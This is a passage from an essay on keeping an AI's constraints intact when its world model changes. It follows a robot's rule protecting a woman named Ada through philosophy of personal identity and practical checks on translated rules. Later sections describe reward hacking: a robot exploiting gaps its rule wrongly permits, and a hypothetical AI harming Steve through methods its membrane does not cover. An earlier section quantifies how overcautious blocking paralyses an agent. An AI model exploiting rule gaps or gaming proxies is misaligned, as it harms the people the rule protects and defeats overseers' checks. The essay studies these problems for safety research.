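The formula doesn't specify how to score environments that correspond to nothing in the old model. In Armstrong's main example, a factory handles smooth red cubes, called rubes, and furry blue eggs, called bleggs, and an AI's reward is the number of red objects. As long as every object is a rube or a blegg, counting the red objects, the smooth objects or the cubes gives the same total, so all three rewards are refactorings. But the totals differ if there is even one furry red cube among a trillion ordinary objects.

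A reward that counted every red object except the next one to arrive would also match all the old cases. To exclude such rewards, Armstrong considers only *natural* refactorings, which have a simple definition in terms of the new features. The new model splinters the reward if no natural refactoring exists or if several exist and disagree. He leaves open how to measure simplicity and how much disagreement to tolerate. In slides on the mathematics, he also lists as a weak point that transitions between models are "not so easy to understand".

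The same test works for a prohibition. Suppose the robot has three simple candidates for what violates Ada's boundary:

| Case | Something breaks her skin | An object or substance enters her body | Someone acts on her body against her decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker stabs her | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A neighbour waves to her | No | No | No |
| A surgeon operates with her consent | Yes | Yes | No |
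| A visitor breathes out beside her | No | Yes | No |
| Someone slips alcohol into her juice | No | Yes | Yes |

If the programmers had only the first two cases in mind, all three candidates fit what they meant. The other cases splinter the rule.

A program could detect splintering by looking for such disagreements, without being told in advance which features matter. In another version of the factory, the AI discovers that all the rubes in its training contained palladium and all the bleggs contained vanadium, but that the metals are often reversed elsewhere. It now has two natural ways to sort the objects, by appearance or by metal. The conflict between them shows that conditions have changed in a way neither the AI nor its trainers had detected.

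Armstrong advises comparing each new model with the original training cases rather than with the latest translation. Suppose the AI can see only colour during its training, so it learns to count red objects. It then moves to a place where colour and shape vary independently, but it still sees only colour, so it has no reason to change the rule. When it later becomes able to see shape, the obvious translation of "count the red objects" is the same rule, and the AI finds no ambiguity. If it had compared its new model directly with the training cases, it would have found that its trainers might have meant cubes. After several changes of model, the robot should likewise return to the cases that Ada's programmers first judged.

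AIXI could not make this comparison, because it only reweights its programs and never replaces one model with another.

In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong treats new surroundings and new ontologies as versions of one problem, on a continuum with changes of ontology at one end. Koen Holtman objects that they are different events. In his example, a classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs learns to tell them apart by colour, then misclassifies a white cat. The classifier is out of distribution, meaning that its inputs no longer resemble its training data, but it still uses the same features and has not refined its model. Holtman thinks the distinction matters for prevention. Designers can guard against unfamiliar inputs by controlling the surroundings or detecting the change, but to prevent dangerous refinements they have to alter the learning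 system itself. He agrees that once either has happened, the remedies may be much the same, such as switching the agent off.

Holtman's distinction matters for Ada because the programmers would need two alarms, one for unfamiliar camera images and one for changes to the robot's model, even if both led to the same response. The robot could replace Ada in its model with a chart of blocked cells while every camera image was familiar, so the first alarm would not go off. If someone took the robot to work in a hospital without changing its model, the second alarm would not detect the move.

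### Moral questions inside a translation

The simplest refactoring can be wrong. A commenter on Armstrong's work imagined that the factory's manager puts one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. The simplest extension of the sorting rule would apply to these two objects, but the manager wants the robot to leave them alone. To make this exception, the robot needs to know what the display is for.

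Arbital's diamond maximiser faces a similar choice when it learns about neutrons. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but its atoms are heavier because they have two extra neutrons. The agent could know everything about carbon-14 and still have to decide whether a carbon-14 diamond counts as a diamond.

According to Arbital, we are in the same position with chimpanzees. As long as "person" means a whole human being, we do not have to decide how much chimpanzees matter. If we redefine it in terms of brain regions and mental abilities, we have to decide whether it includes them. Chimpanzees can plan and feel empathy, but they have smaller frontal cortexes than humans and no recursive language. No measurement can determine how much we should care about such a mind. An engineer who set a minimum frontal cortex size just to get Ada's rule working again would have settled the moral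 status of chimpanzees by accident.

Dalrymple's example of the surgeon's knife is one of the easier cases, because crossing Ada's boundary violates it only if the crossing goes against her own decision process. The case is harder if she arrives at the hospital unconscious and has never said what she would want. "Do nothing she has refused" permits an emergency operation, while "do nothing she has not agreed to" forbids it. The two rules give the same answer whenever Ada can say what she wants, so the programmers might never have noticed the difference.

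In a comment on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a reader asked when a fetus or baby gets its own boundary. A fetus lies inside its mother's body, so a rule that gave both of them full protection might forbid treating either. Derek Parfit's *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) suggests that we expect an exact answer only if we think of personhood as a further fact, separate from properties such as rationality. If personhood consists of those properties and they develop gradually, there may be no precise moment when an embryo becomes a person. Somebody would still have to choose a starting point for a yes-or-no prohibition.

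The same reader asked whether euthanasia always violates a boundary, if bodily boundaries depend on life continuing. It does if the rule protects Ada's metabolism above all, but it may not if the rule puts her decisions first. The reader also asked which toxins one may give another person, and how much. The carbon dioxide in a visitor's breath is harmless in an ordinary room but could build up to a dangerous level in a small sealed one, so the amount matters most. With alcohol, consent can matter more. Ada can pour herself a glass of wine, but slipping the same amount of alcohol into her juice is assault. The reader could not think of one convincing rule for all these cases.

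One option is to follow the boundaries that the law already protects. The reader pointed out that this would make AI systems easier to deploy, and that property lines and the powers of towns already depend on local law and custom. But laws on euthanasia and abortion differ between countries, so crossing Ada's boundary could become permissible when she took a train abroad.

Some answers are clearly better than others even where none is uniquely correct. Armstrong discusses how the concept of happiness might change in a strange future where people might lack a continuous sense of identity. He thinks we will have to choose how to extend the concept, but that statues of happy people should not count, whatever we choose.

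### Forbidding every possible violation

A cautious robot could forbid any action that at least one candidate translation counts as a violation. Armstrong similarly recommends that an AI become more conservative the more its reward splinters. But the more candidates there are, the more harmless actions this rule blocks. Suppose each candidate wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions, and the candidates' mistakes are independent. With 20 candidates, 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of harmless actions get past all of them, and the robot blocks the other 64%.

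| Number of candidates | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

If the mistakes at each step are also independent, only about one in 28,500 plans with ten harmless steps gets past all 20 candidates, which leaves the robot almost unable to act.

With real candidates, the robot would probably block fewer harmless actions, because the candidates come from the same examples and tend to make the same mistakes. If all 20 flagged the same harmless actions, the robot would block only 5%. But candidates that agree this much add little protection, since they will probably also miss the same violations.

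The programmers could have the robot block an action only when several candidates flag it. With a threshold of four out of 20, it would block just 1.6% of harmless actions under the original assumptions. But voting suits measurement errors better than moral disagreements. If only one candidate classifies reading Ada's thoughts as a violation, the robot will allow it, even though that candidate may be the only correct one. And if no candidate covers thought-reading, the robot will allow it even under a policy that blocks any action with a single flag.

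Planning around the ambiguity is often better than voting. If one route to the kitchen passes close enough to Ada for the candidates to disagree, the robot can take another without knowing exactly where her boundary lies. This works for most errands, but not for a patient who needs an emergency operation or a pregnant woman whose treatment might harm the fetus. In those cases doing nothing may also cause serious harm, and the robot cannot avoid the disputed question by choosing a different plan.

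### Asking people

The robot could ask people about the disputed cases, but asking about every action that the cautious policy flags would take a lot of their time. With 20 independent candidates, a robot that performed 100 harmless actions a day would ask about 64 of them. The programmers would soon be tempted to approve requests without reading them.

The robot may also have to translate "programmer" into its new model before it can ask anyone how to translate "person". A fixed text channel avoids this problem, but the robot would then treat whoever uses the keyboard as the programmer. For questions of consent, the programmers may be the wrong people to ask, since only Ada can agree to her own operation.

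Even the right people may not have an answer. Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people have but have not described in enough detail from preferences that are not yet definite. Asking more questions helps with the first kind, but with the second, the robot may get whatever answer its wording suggests. Ada might agree to let it "adjust a few synapses" but refuse to let it "change what you want", even if both phrases describe the same procedure. Somebody has to choose the description, and a robot trying to complete its errands is badly placed to do so.

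### Extrapolating from easy cases

A program would save people trouble if it could learn from the cases they find easy and work out the others by itself. The Alignment Research Center asked for feedback on a version of this problem in which an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One response argued that no program could automatically work out the harder cases from a limited set of easy answers with a guarantee of safety.

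The argument concerns a program that receives a predictive model and people's answers to a yes-or-no question in easy cases. It then builds a reporter, which reads the model's internal calculations to answer the question in other cases. For Ada, the question might be "Is her boundary intact?" The reporter must meet two conditions:

1. It never answers yes when the true answer is no.
2. It answers yes in at least one case beyond the easy ones.

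Since every yes is correct, the newly answered cases can join the easy ones, and the program can run again on the larger set. If it can always find a suitable predictive model for the next round, the process can stop only when it answers every case correctly. The response does not prove that the process would reach that point.

Some of those cases would be very strange. In the response's example, surgery replaces a pet dog's body with its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ looks healthy, but the dog starves because its reversed body cannot use any food on Earth. The same change would not make a diamond any worse. The program needs information about what people value in dogs to determine that moving a dog is harmless and mirroring it is not. Yet the easy cases were deliberately factual, which raises the argument's question of where that information came from. Stopping before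 such cases takes the same information, because the program has to detect which changes would matter to people.

Commenters offered several responses to the argument. One suggested that the program could answer "ambiguous" in the strangest cases and never settle them, and a planner would then choose plans for which the answer was clear. Another pointed out that the argument begins with questions that have objective answers but ends with cases whose meaning depends on human values. If the set includes those cases from the start, the assumption that a suitable model always exists was already far-fetched, so an odd result is unsurprising. A third thought that the program might safely extend its answers to a limited set of further cases, such as the logical consequences of the easy ones, and then stop.

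The replies show that a program might extend people's answers a little way without knowing all their values. They help less with Ada's rule, because the answer to "Is her boundary intact?" depends on values almost from the start, as the glass of wine shows. The guarantee would also have to be nearly perfect. If each round had an independent 1% chance of adding a wrong yes, the chance of at least one after 100 rounds would be 63%, and the program would treat any wrong yes as established fact in later rounds. According to the response itself, people could study a new model piece by piece and adapt their concepts as they went. That would be slow, but they would at least know what they cared about.

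### Whether the rule should stay strict

If the robot's finer model represents Ada as a collection of mental and physical processes, should her boundary be as hard to override as before?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick calls prohibitions of this kind side constraints. A side constraint limits what an agent may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of reducing violations of that constraint. Suppose the robot could prevent two burglaries elsewhere by breaking into Ada's home. An agent trying to minimise break-ins would do it, but a side constraint forbids it. Nozick's reason is that people are separate. Each has only one life, and when one person suffers for the sake of others, no larger being both suffers the harm and enjoys the benefit.

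Derek Parfit (1984) argues in *Reasons and Persons* that this separateness may matter less than it seems. His argument has five premises:

1. A person's existence consists of a brain, a body and a series of connected physical and mental events. There is no further entity, such as a soul. Parfit calls this view reductionism.
2. Most of us assume that being the same person over time involves a further fact. If it does not, personal identity involves less than we thought, or is "less deep".
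3. To say that two people are separate is only to deny that they are the same person. So if identity is less deep, separateness is too.
4. When a morally important fact turns out to be less deep, it becomes more plausible that it is less important.
5. The ban on burdening one person merely to benefit others rests partly on the separateness of persons.

If all five are right, the ban has less support than it would if persons were something more. Parfit says the boundaries between lives would then be more like those between countries than those between the squares of a chessboard.

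Parfit accepts the objection that a benefit to a stranger cannot compensate Ada for her injury, but he separates compensation from moral weight. A utilitarian can agree that Ada gets nothing in return and still think that a large enough benefit to others outweighs her injury.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. In the 1973 essay, Parfit compares persons with nations. Most people think that a nation is only its citizens, living and acting together. They would not accept more total suffering just to share it more equally between the histories of two nations. On a reductionist view, he suggests, we might come to think the same about two people. But he says that reductionism only makes this conclusion more plausible and does not entail it. A robot that inferred "their boundaries matter less" directly from "persons consist of parts" would be treating a disputed moral premise as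 a discovery about the brain.

Reductionism could also make a protective rule apply more widely. In one of Parfit's cases, we must decide whether to impose a hardship on a child, either for the child's own greater benefit as an adult or for a similar benefit to someone else. Most people think the first is easier to justify, because the same person gains. But if the child has only weak psychological connections to the future adult, the first may seem unfair in much the same way as the second. Parfit therefore separates a principle's scope, meaning the cases it covers, from its weight. He thinks reductionism widens the scope of principles of fairness but reduces their weight, and that the combined effect may favour utilitarianism.

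A wider scope would complicate consent. Parfit imagines a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates and signs a document giving the land to the peasants, which only his wife's consent can revoke. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind, and tells her to regard the man who asks as someone else. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. His wife may feel that he cannot release her from the promise, because she made it to the young man, who no longer exists. If Ada at 30 told the robot never to let her enter a care home, a robot that reasoned like the wife might stop her from entering one at 80, when she wanted to go. Parfit notes that most of us think people of sound mind can always release others from promises made to them. A rule about Ada's *present* decisions would follow that view.

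Other ways of dividing up a life cause similar trouble. Shoemaker (2002), in *Disintegrated persons and distributive principles*, stresses that psychological connections hold in different degrees both within one person and between different people. A robot that drew boundaries by these connections alone might group Ada more closely with her husband than with her childhood self. Kowalczyk (2022), in *Johnston versus Johnston*, discusses "personites", which are like persons but shorter-lived. The philosopher Mark Johnston argues that personites don't exist, because they would have the same moral status as persons, which he finds untenable. Kowalczyk replies that his arguments fail, and that a plausible ethics is possible even if personites have that status. If the robot's model included an Ada who existed only this week, and the rule protected her separately, a painful operation that helped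 Ada next year would burden someone who never got the benefit.

Johnston's *Reasons and reductionism* (*Reasons and reductionism* (1992)) resists the step from "less deep" to "less important".

He argues that many boundaries in ordinary life follow our deepest practical concerns rather than the basic divisions of reality. If those concerns survive criticism, he says, the boundaries are as "deep" as anything gets. The dispute then depends on why people care about separateness. If they care only because they believe in souls, losing that belief may rightly weaken their concern. If they care because Ada is the one who has to live with her injury, that remains true whatever she is made of.

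In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Christine Korsgaard grants for the sake of argument that there is no deep fact of identity, but says that people still have practical reasons to regard themselves as single agents. Ada has conflicting desires but only one body, so she has to settle on one course of action. Even the two halves of her brain would have to agree, since neither would get anything done if they sent contradictory orders to her limbs. When she deliberates, she also has to think of herself as choosing between her desires, not as waiting to see which is strongest. And since careers, friendships and most other things that matter to her take time, she has to identify with her future. Korsgaard compares a person to a state, which citizens create by adopting a way to make decisions together, whereas Parfit's nation has only a shared history and territory.

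Korsgaard, following Kant, distinguishes two standpoints. Someone who wants to predict Ada can treat her actions as events with causes, but Ada has to treat them as her own when she decides what to do. A more detailed model of her brain improves the predictions, but she still has to decide. This gives the robot's designers a reason to protect her decisions that does not depend on how detailed the robot's model of her is.

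It also suggests which changes to forbid. Korsgaard notes that philosophers' stories about lost identity often involve mad surgeons who alter someone's memories or character, and she thinks they disturb us partly because the change comes from outside. If Ada chose a drug to overcome her cowardice, she could change greatly and remain the same person in the sense that matters to her. The device under her chair changes much less, but does so without her taking any part.

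Korsgaard leaves some cases open, such as a person transformed by grief or trauma. Her argument makes the human body the basic unit only while technology stays roughly as it is. She also accepts that groups can act as single agents for some purposes. A newborn does not yet deliberate, so it would need protection on other grounds.

A strict rule may not need a deep fact about persons. Parfit remarks that the duty to keep promises seems less vulnerable to his argument than the idea that wrongdoers deserve punishment, perhaps because promising is a convention. A prohibition that people impose on a robot is partly a convention too. Ada may want to know that the robot will not weigh her safety against its errands, and she can be sure of that only if the rule stays strict.

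## Checking a translated constraint

Suppose the robot has switched to its new model and has a translated version of the rule about Ada. Someone must decide whether to let the robot back into her corridor. The checks below start with the one that takes the least work, and a rule that fails one check should be repaired before anyone tries the next.

### Does the rule still forbid anything?

Engineers who verify chips and software have long known about vacuous satisfaction. They use model checkers, programs that test whether every possible run of a system obeys a written specification. *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?*, by Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman, gives the example "every request is eventually granted", which a system satisfies if nobody ever sends a request. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), commercial model checkers now routinely test for this fault, but hand-written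 checks for AI agents have no equivalent.

The programmers can write plans that obviously violate Ada's boundary, such as driving into her chair, and see whether the rule rejects them. They should write these plans as motor commands in a simulated corridor, because they can't express "drive into Ada" in a new model that doesn't include her. They can also change one thing at a time, which Chockler and colleagues discuss as coverage. If they move Ada into the path of a permitted plan and the rule still permits it, her position probably has no effect on the rule.

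An unchanged verdict can also have a harmless cause. If the rule can recognise Ada by either her face or her voice, removing only one of them leaves the verdict the same. Chockler and colleagues give each part a degree of responsibility, 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before removing that part changes the verdict. Here *k* is 1 for both face and voice, so each scores 1/2. A part whose removal would never change the verdict scores 0.

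Checking only that a translated constraint still forbids something misses drift, because a rule that protects Ada's photograph instead of Ada would pass. It also misses paralysis, because a rule that forbids everything would pass.

### Does it still allow ordinary life around her?

A validator is a program that accepts or rejects an AI's proposed actions. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) calls a validator safe if it never accepts an invalid action. A validator that rejects everything is therefore safe, but useless. Heng says a validator makes progress if it accepts something whenever a valid action exists, and is complete if it accepts every valid action.

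Progress is a low standard, because a robot allowed only to stand still could meet it. The programmers also need a list of ordinary acts that the rule should allow, such as passing Ada at a normal distance, switching on a lamp, or bringing her the tea she asked for. Ada should help write the list so that it doesn't suit only the robot's errands.

A vacuous rule passes this check with full marks, so a pass means little unless the rule has also rejected the obvious violations.

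### Does it give the right verdict on clear cases?

Before the change, the programmers should save a file of cases on which everyone agrees, including some that involve no contact. A commenter on *agent membranes and formalizing safety* asked whether distracting you by speaking pierces your membrane, and whether destroying all your food without touching you does. Destroying Ada's food could go in the file, but distracting her probably could not, because people would disagree about it. The file will catch drift if it includes cases, such as Ada in the dark or beside a mirror, that separate Ada from likely substitutes.

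Checking a translated constraint only against past cases will not catch errors about situations that have never arisen. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) compared more than thirty ways of testing whether a simple model is a valid summary of a detailed one. An old model should be related to a finer new one in this way. They used simulated systems, including a gas and a microprocessor, and deliberately broke some of the summaries. Tests based only on observing the systems could not reliably identify the broken summaries. The successful tests involved intervening on the systems, including changing variables that the summary treated as irrelevant.

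In one experiment, a variable can take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, but it only reaches 0 or 2 unless someone intervenes. A model that responds to values of 1 and above gives the same results as one that responds to values of 2 and above, until someone sets the variable to 1. Suppose that 0 means Ada refuses and 2 means she agrees. If a sedative left her at 1, drowsy and half agreeing, a rule with the lower threshold would count this as consent, even though it had classified every recorded case correctly.

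Méloux and colleagues found that detecting an error that affects a fraction *p* of cases takes a number of tests proportional to 1/*p*. The programmers would need to test about 3,000 randomly chosen plans to have a 95% chance of finding an error that affects one plan in 1,000. A wrong translation map can pass even the best measure in the comparison if the map is complicated enough.

### Does it survive relabelling and a round trip?

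De Blanc wanted the translation to ignore how the states are labelled. To test this, the programmers can shuffle the names of the new states, translate again, and see whether the rule closes the same places in the real corridor. They have to apply the same renaming to any known pairs. If the result changes, it depended on something arbitrary, such as the order of a list or the starting point of the search.

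The test can expose a tie like the one between Ada's room and Ben's, but it cannot show which answer is right. Each new search has an even chance of swapping the two rooms, so ten independent searches would all give the same answer only about once in 512 attempts.

One can check a translated rule by translating it back into the old model and comparing the result with the original. With de Blanc's maps, the ban on old cell 3 comes back with a value of 0.856 in cell 3 and 0.134 in cell 2. This loss shows that the new model does not fully distinguish the two cells.

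A wrong translation can still produce a perfect round trip. *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space* (Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen, 2020) studies a program that learns to translate between two collections of images without matched pairs, for example from one type of medical scan to another. Its training rewards accurate round trips. The paper proves that if a collection can be rearranged without changing its overall statistics, the program can apply the rearrangement on the way out and undo it on the way back without lowering its score. In the paper's experiments, neural networks learned such rearrangements. A map that swaps Ada and Ben in both directions passes the round-trip check for the same reason.

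### Does translating in two steps match translating in one?

Once the robot has changed models twice, the programmers can translate the original rule directly into the newest model and compare the result with the version translated through the intermediate model. Heng illustrates the kind of error this can find with three agents that record a beam's length in different units. One converts millimetres to inches by dividing by 25 instead of 25.4. The conversion looks plausible by itself, but a length of 1 metre comes back as 1.016 metres after passing through all three agents.

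Heng also examined 45 public networks of links between ontologies (formal lists of categories). In 23 networks, a chain of "same as" links joined two categories that one of the lists kept separate, and comparing the lists two at a time could not detect this. A hospital's robot might similarly link Ada's record to a moving object, and that object to Ben's face.

The overall error can be large even when the error at each step is small. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) describes a model of a room with two air conditioners, and simplifies it by removing the influence of one and then the other. With both at their top setting, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (with natural logarithms) is 0.22 for the first step and 0.39 for the second, but 1.52 for the two together. The original model gives a 39% chance of a temperature above the lowest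 value, while the final model gives about 1.2% by the paper's formulas, though the paper prints 0.01%. Rischel and Weichwald show that the overall error can be arbitrarily large even when the error at each step is arbitrarily small.

They propose a different measure, under which the total error never exceeds the sum of the errors at each step. Méloux and colleagues prove the same for total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two models assign to the same event, provided the interventions tested at each level correspond. With such a measure, five successive translations with errors of at most 1% each have a combined error of at most 5%.

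The comparison cannot reveal a mistake that both routes share. It also requires an independent direct translation. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) points out that a simple chain of maps contains no loop to test.

### The effect of repeated shifts

As an illustration, we can take the 0.856 from de Blanc's corridor as the chance that one change of model preserves the identity of Ada's protected state. If the changes are independent, the chance that all of them preserve it falls quickly:

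| Changes of model | Chance that every change preserves it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86% |
| 2 | 73% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 46% |
| 10 | 21% |

Nobody has measured this for a real robot, and the original figure is for a round trip through one pair of small models. Real errors may also be correlated. If a single cause, such as Ada's resemblance to her twin, makes all five translations succeed or fail together, the chance that all five succeed stays at 86%. If no two translations ever fail together, it falls to 28%.

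If errors are independent, each change would have to be about 99% reliable for the protection to have a 95% chance of surviving five changes. Going back to the original rule and cases each time, as Armstrong advises, would keep old errors out of the next translation. But the newest model may have much less in common with the original model than with the one just before it.

### Keeping the old model as a second judge

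The programmers could keep the old model running and let the robot act only if the original rule and the translated one both permit the plan. The original rule can then block a plan however little the robot believes the old model, whereas the old model's influence shrank with the robot's belief in it when it was only an unlikely hypothesis. If the new model has replaced Ada with a chart of blocked cells, the old one still contains an object called Ada, so the robot can still use the original rule to reject a route that runs into her. This works as long as the robot's sensors and motor commands stay the same.

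The arrangement fails where the old model predicts wrongly, and the robot replaced that model because its predictions were wrong. Suppose Ada is in D, the fourth of the corridor's five cells, and the robot starts at the left end. The old model has only four cells, so it predicts that the robot's second move, into the empty cell C, will take it into cell 3, and it raises an alarm. The programmers see that C is empty and override the alarm. The old model then predicts that the third move will take the robot to the right end, which the old rule allows, and the robot drives into Ada.

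The old model may also be too coarse to judge some plans. Heng shows that a validator can safely approve an action only if it is valid in every situation the validator cannot tell apart from the current one. In one of Heng's examples, a team of AI agents has a limited number of command runs, and the validator records only whether any are left. If some are, it can safely approve one run but not five, because it cannot distinguish ten remaining runs from one. An old model that does not distinguish a visitor's breath from a poisonous gas would likewise have to reject both.

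So the old model may be more useful for alerting people than for vetoing plans automatically. The lack of an alert should give little reassurance when the model's recent predictions have been poor, or when the plan involves something it cannot represent, such as the device under Ada's chair.

### When something searches for the gaps

Random tests are weak evidence about the plans the robot will choose. As with the average error of a natural latent, a good overall result can hide rare mistakes, and a robot looking for the quickest plan is likely to choose one that the rule wrongly permits if it saves time. After 3,000 random tests without a mistake, the programmers can be fairly confident that the rule is wrong about fewer than one plan in 1,000, but a robot that compares 10,000 plans might still find several that the rule wrongly permits.

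Research on reward hacking, in which an AI raises its score but produces worse results, describes this problem for goals. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a traffic example in which higher average speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary driving, but a policy that maximised average speed did worse by the true measure than typical human drivers. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved that if an agent can choose any policy, including random ones, a higher score is guaranteed never to mean a worse true result only when the score or the true measure is constant.

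*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to keep the agent's behaviour close to a familiar reference. For Ada's robot, this would mean staying close to the kinds of plan that people have tested.

The testers can also deliberately search for failures. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) used data from weaker agents, which fail more often, to predict where a stronger agent would fail. In simulations, this found failures with 198 times fewer samples than random testing for driving and 3,100 times fewer for humanoid movement. The programmers could similarly use the robot's planner to look for plans that the new rule permits but people would condemn.

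Thomas Cederborg argues in *A necessary Membrane formalism feature* (2024) that closing every gap people can find is not enough. In his example, an AI aims to hurt a man called Steve while respecting his membrane. The membrane prevents the AI from affecting anything Steve does or experiences and from learning anything inside it. The AI can still create minds that Steve would care about and hurt them without telling him. It doesn't need to read Steve's mind, because someone who already knew him could tell it which minds to create.

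Adding a rule against this particular method would not be enough, because a sufficiently clever AI would find others that no human had thought of. Cederborg concludes that reliable protection has to prevent such an AI from wanting to hurt Steve at all. The membrane must therefore cover the choice of which preferences about Steve the AI adopts. He calls this the Extended Membrane feature and says that it is necessary but far from sufficient.

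The argument concerns a powerful, autonomous AI that takes its goals from billions of people and gives everyone the same kind of membrane. Steve's membrane can't cover everything he cares about, because he and somebody else might want incompatible things done with the same historical monument. Extending everyone's membrane to the AI's preferences about them avoids that contradiction, but the AI could still do things to the monument that Steve hates. Designers can use the feature mainly to reject any formalism that clearly lacks it.

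A commenter preferred to avoid building such an AI. Cederborg agreed, and replied that pointing out a missing feature might persuade a team to abandon a dangerous project. A proof covering every possible plan, like those Dalrymple wanted, would not require anyone to foresee each attack, but it would rule out only what its specification counts as harm. The attack on Steve works because the membrane's definition doesn't count it as harm.

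Ada's robot has no wish to hurt her, so Cederborg's argument does not apply to it directly. Its search for quicker errands can still find gaps in her rule. The Extended Membrane feature would not close these gaps. It depends on recognising which preferences are about Steve, so it would also need translating whenever the AI changed its model. A preference for keeping cell D clear might not mention Ada, even if she is the only person who sits there.
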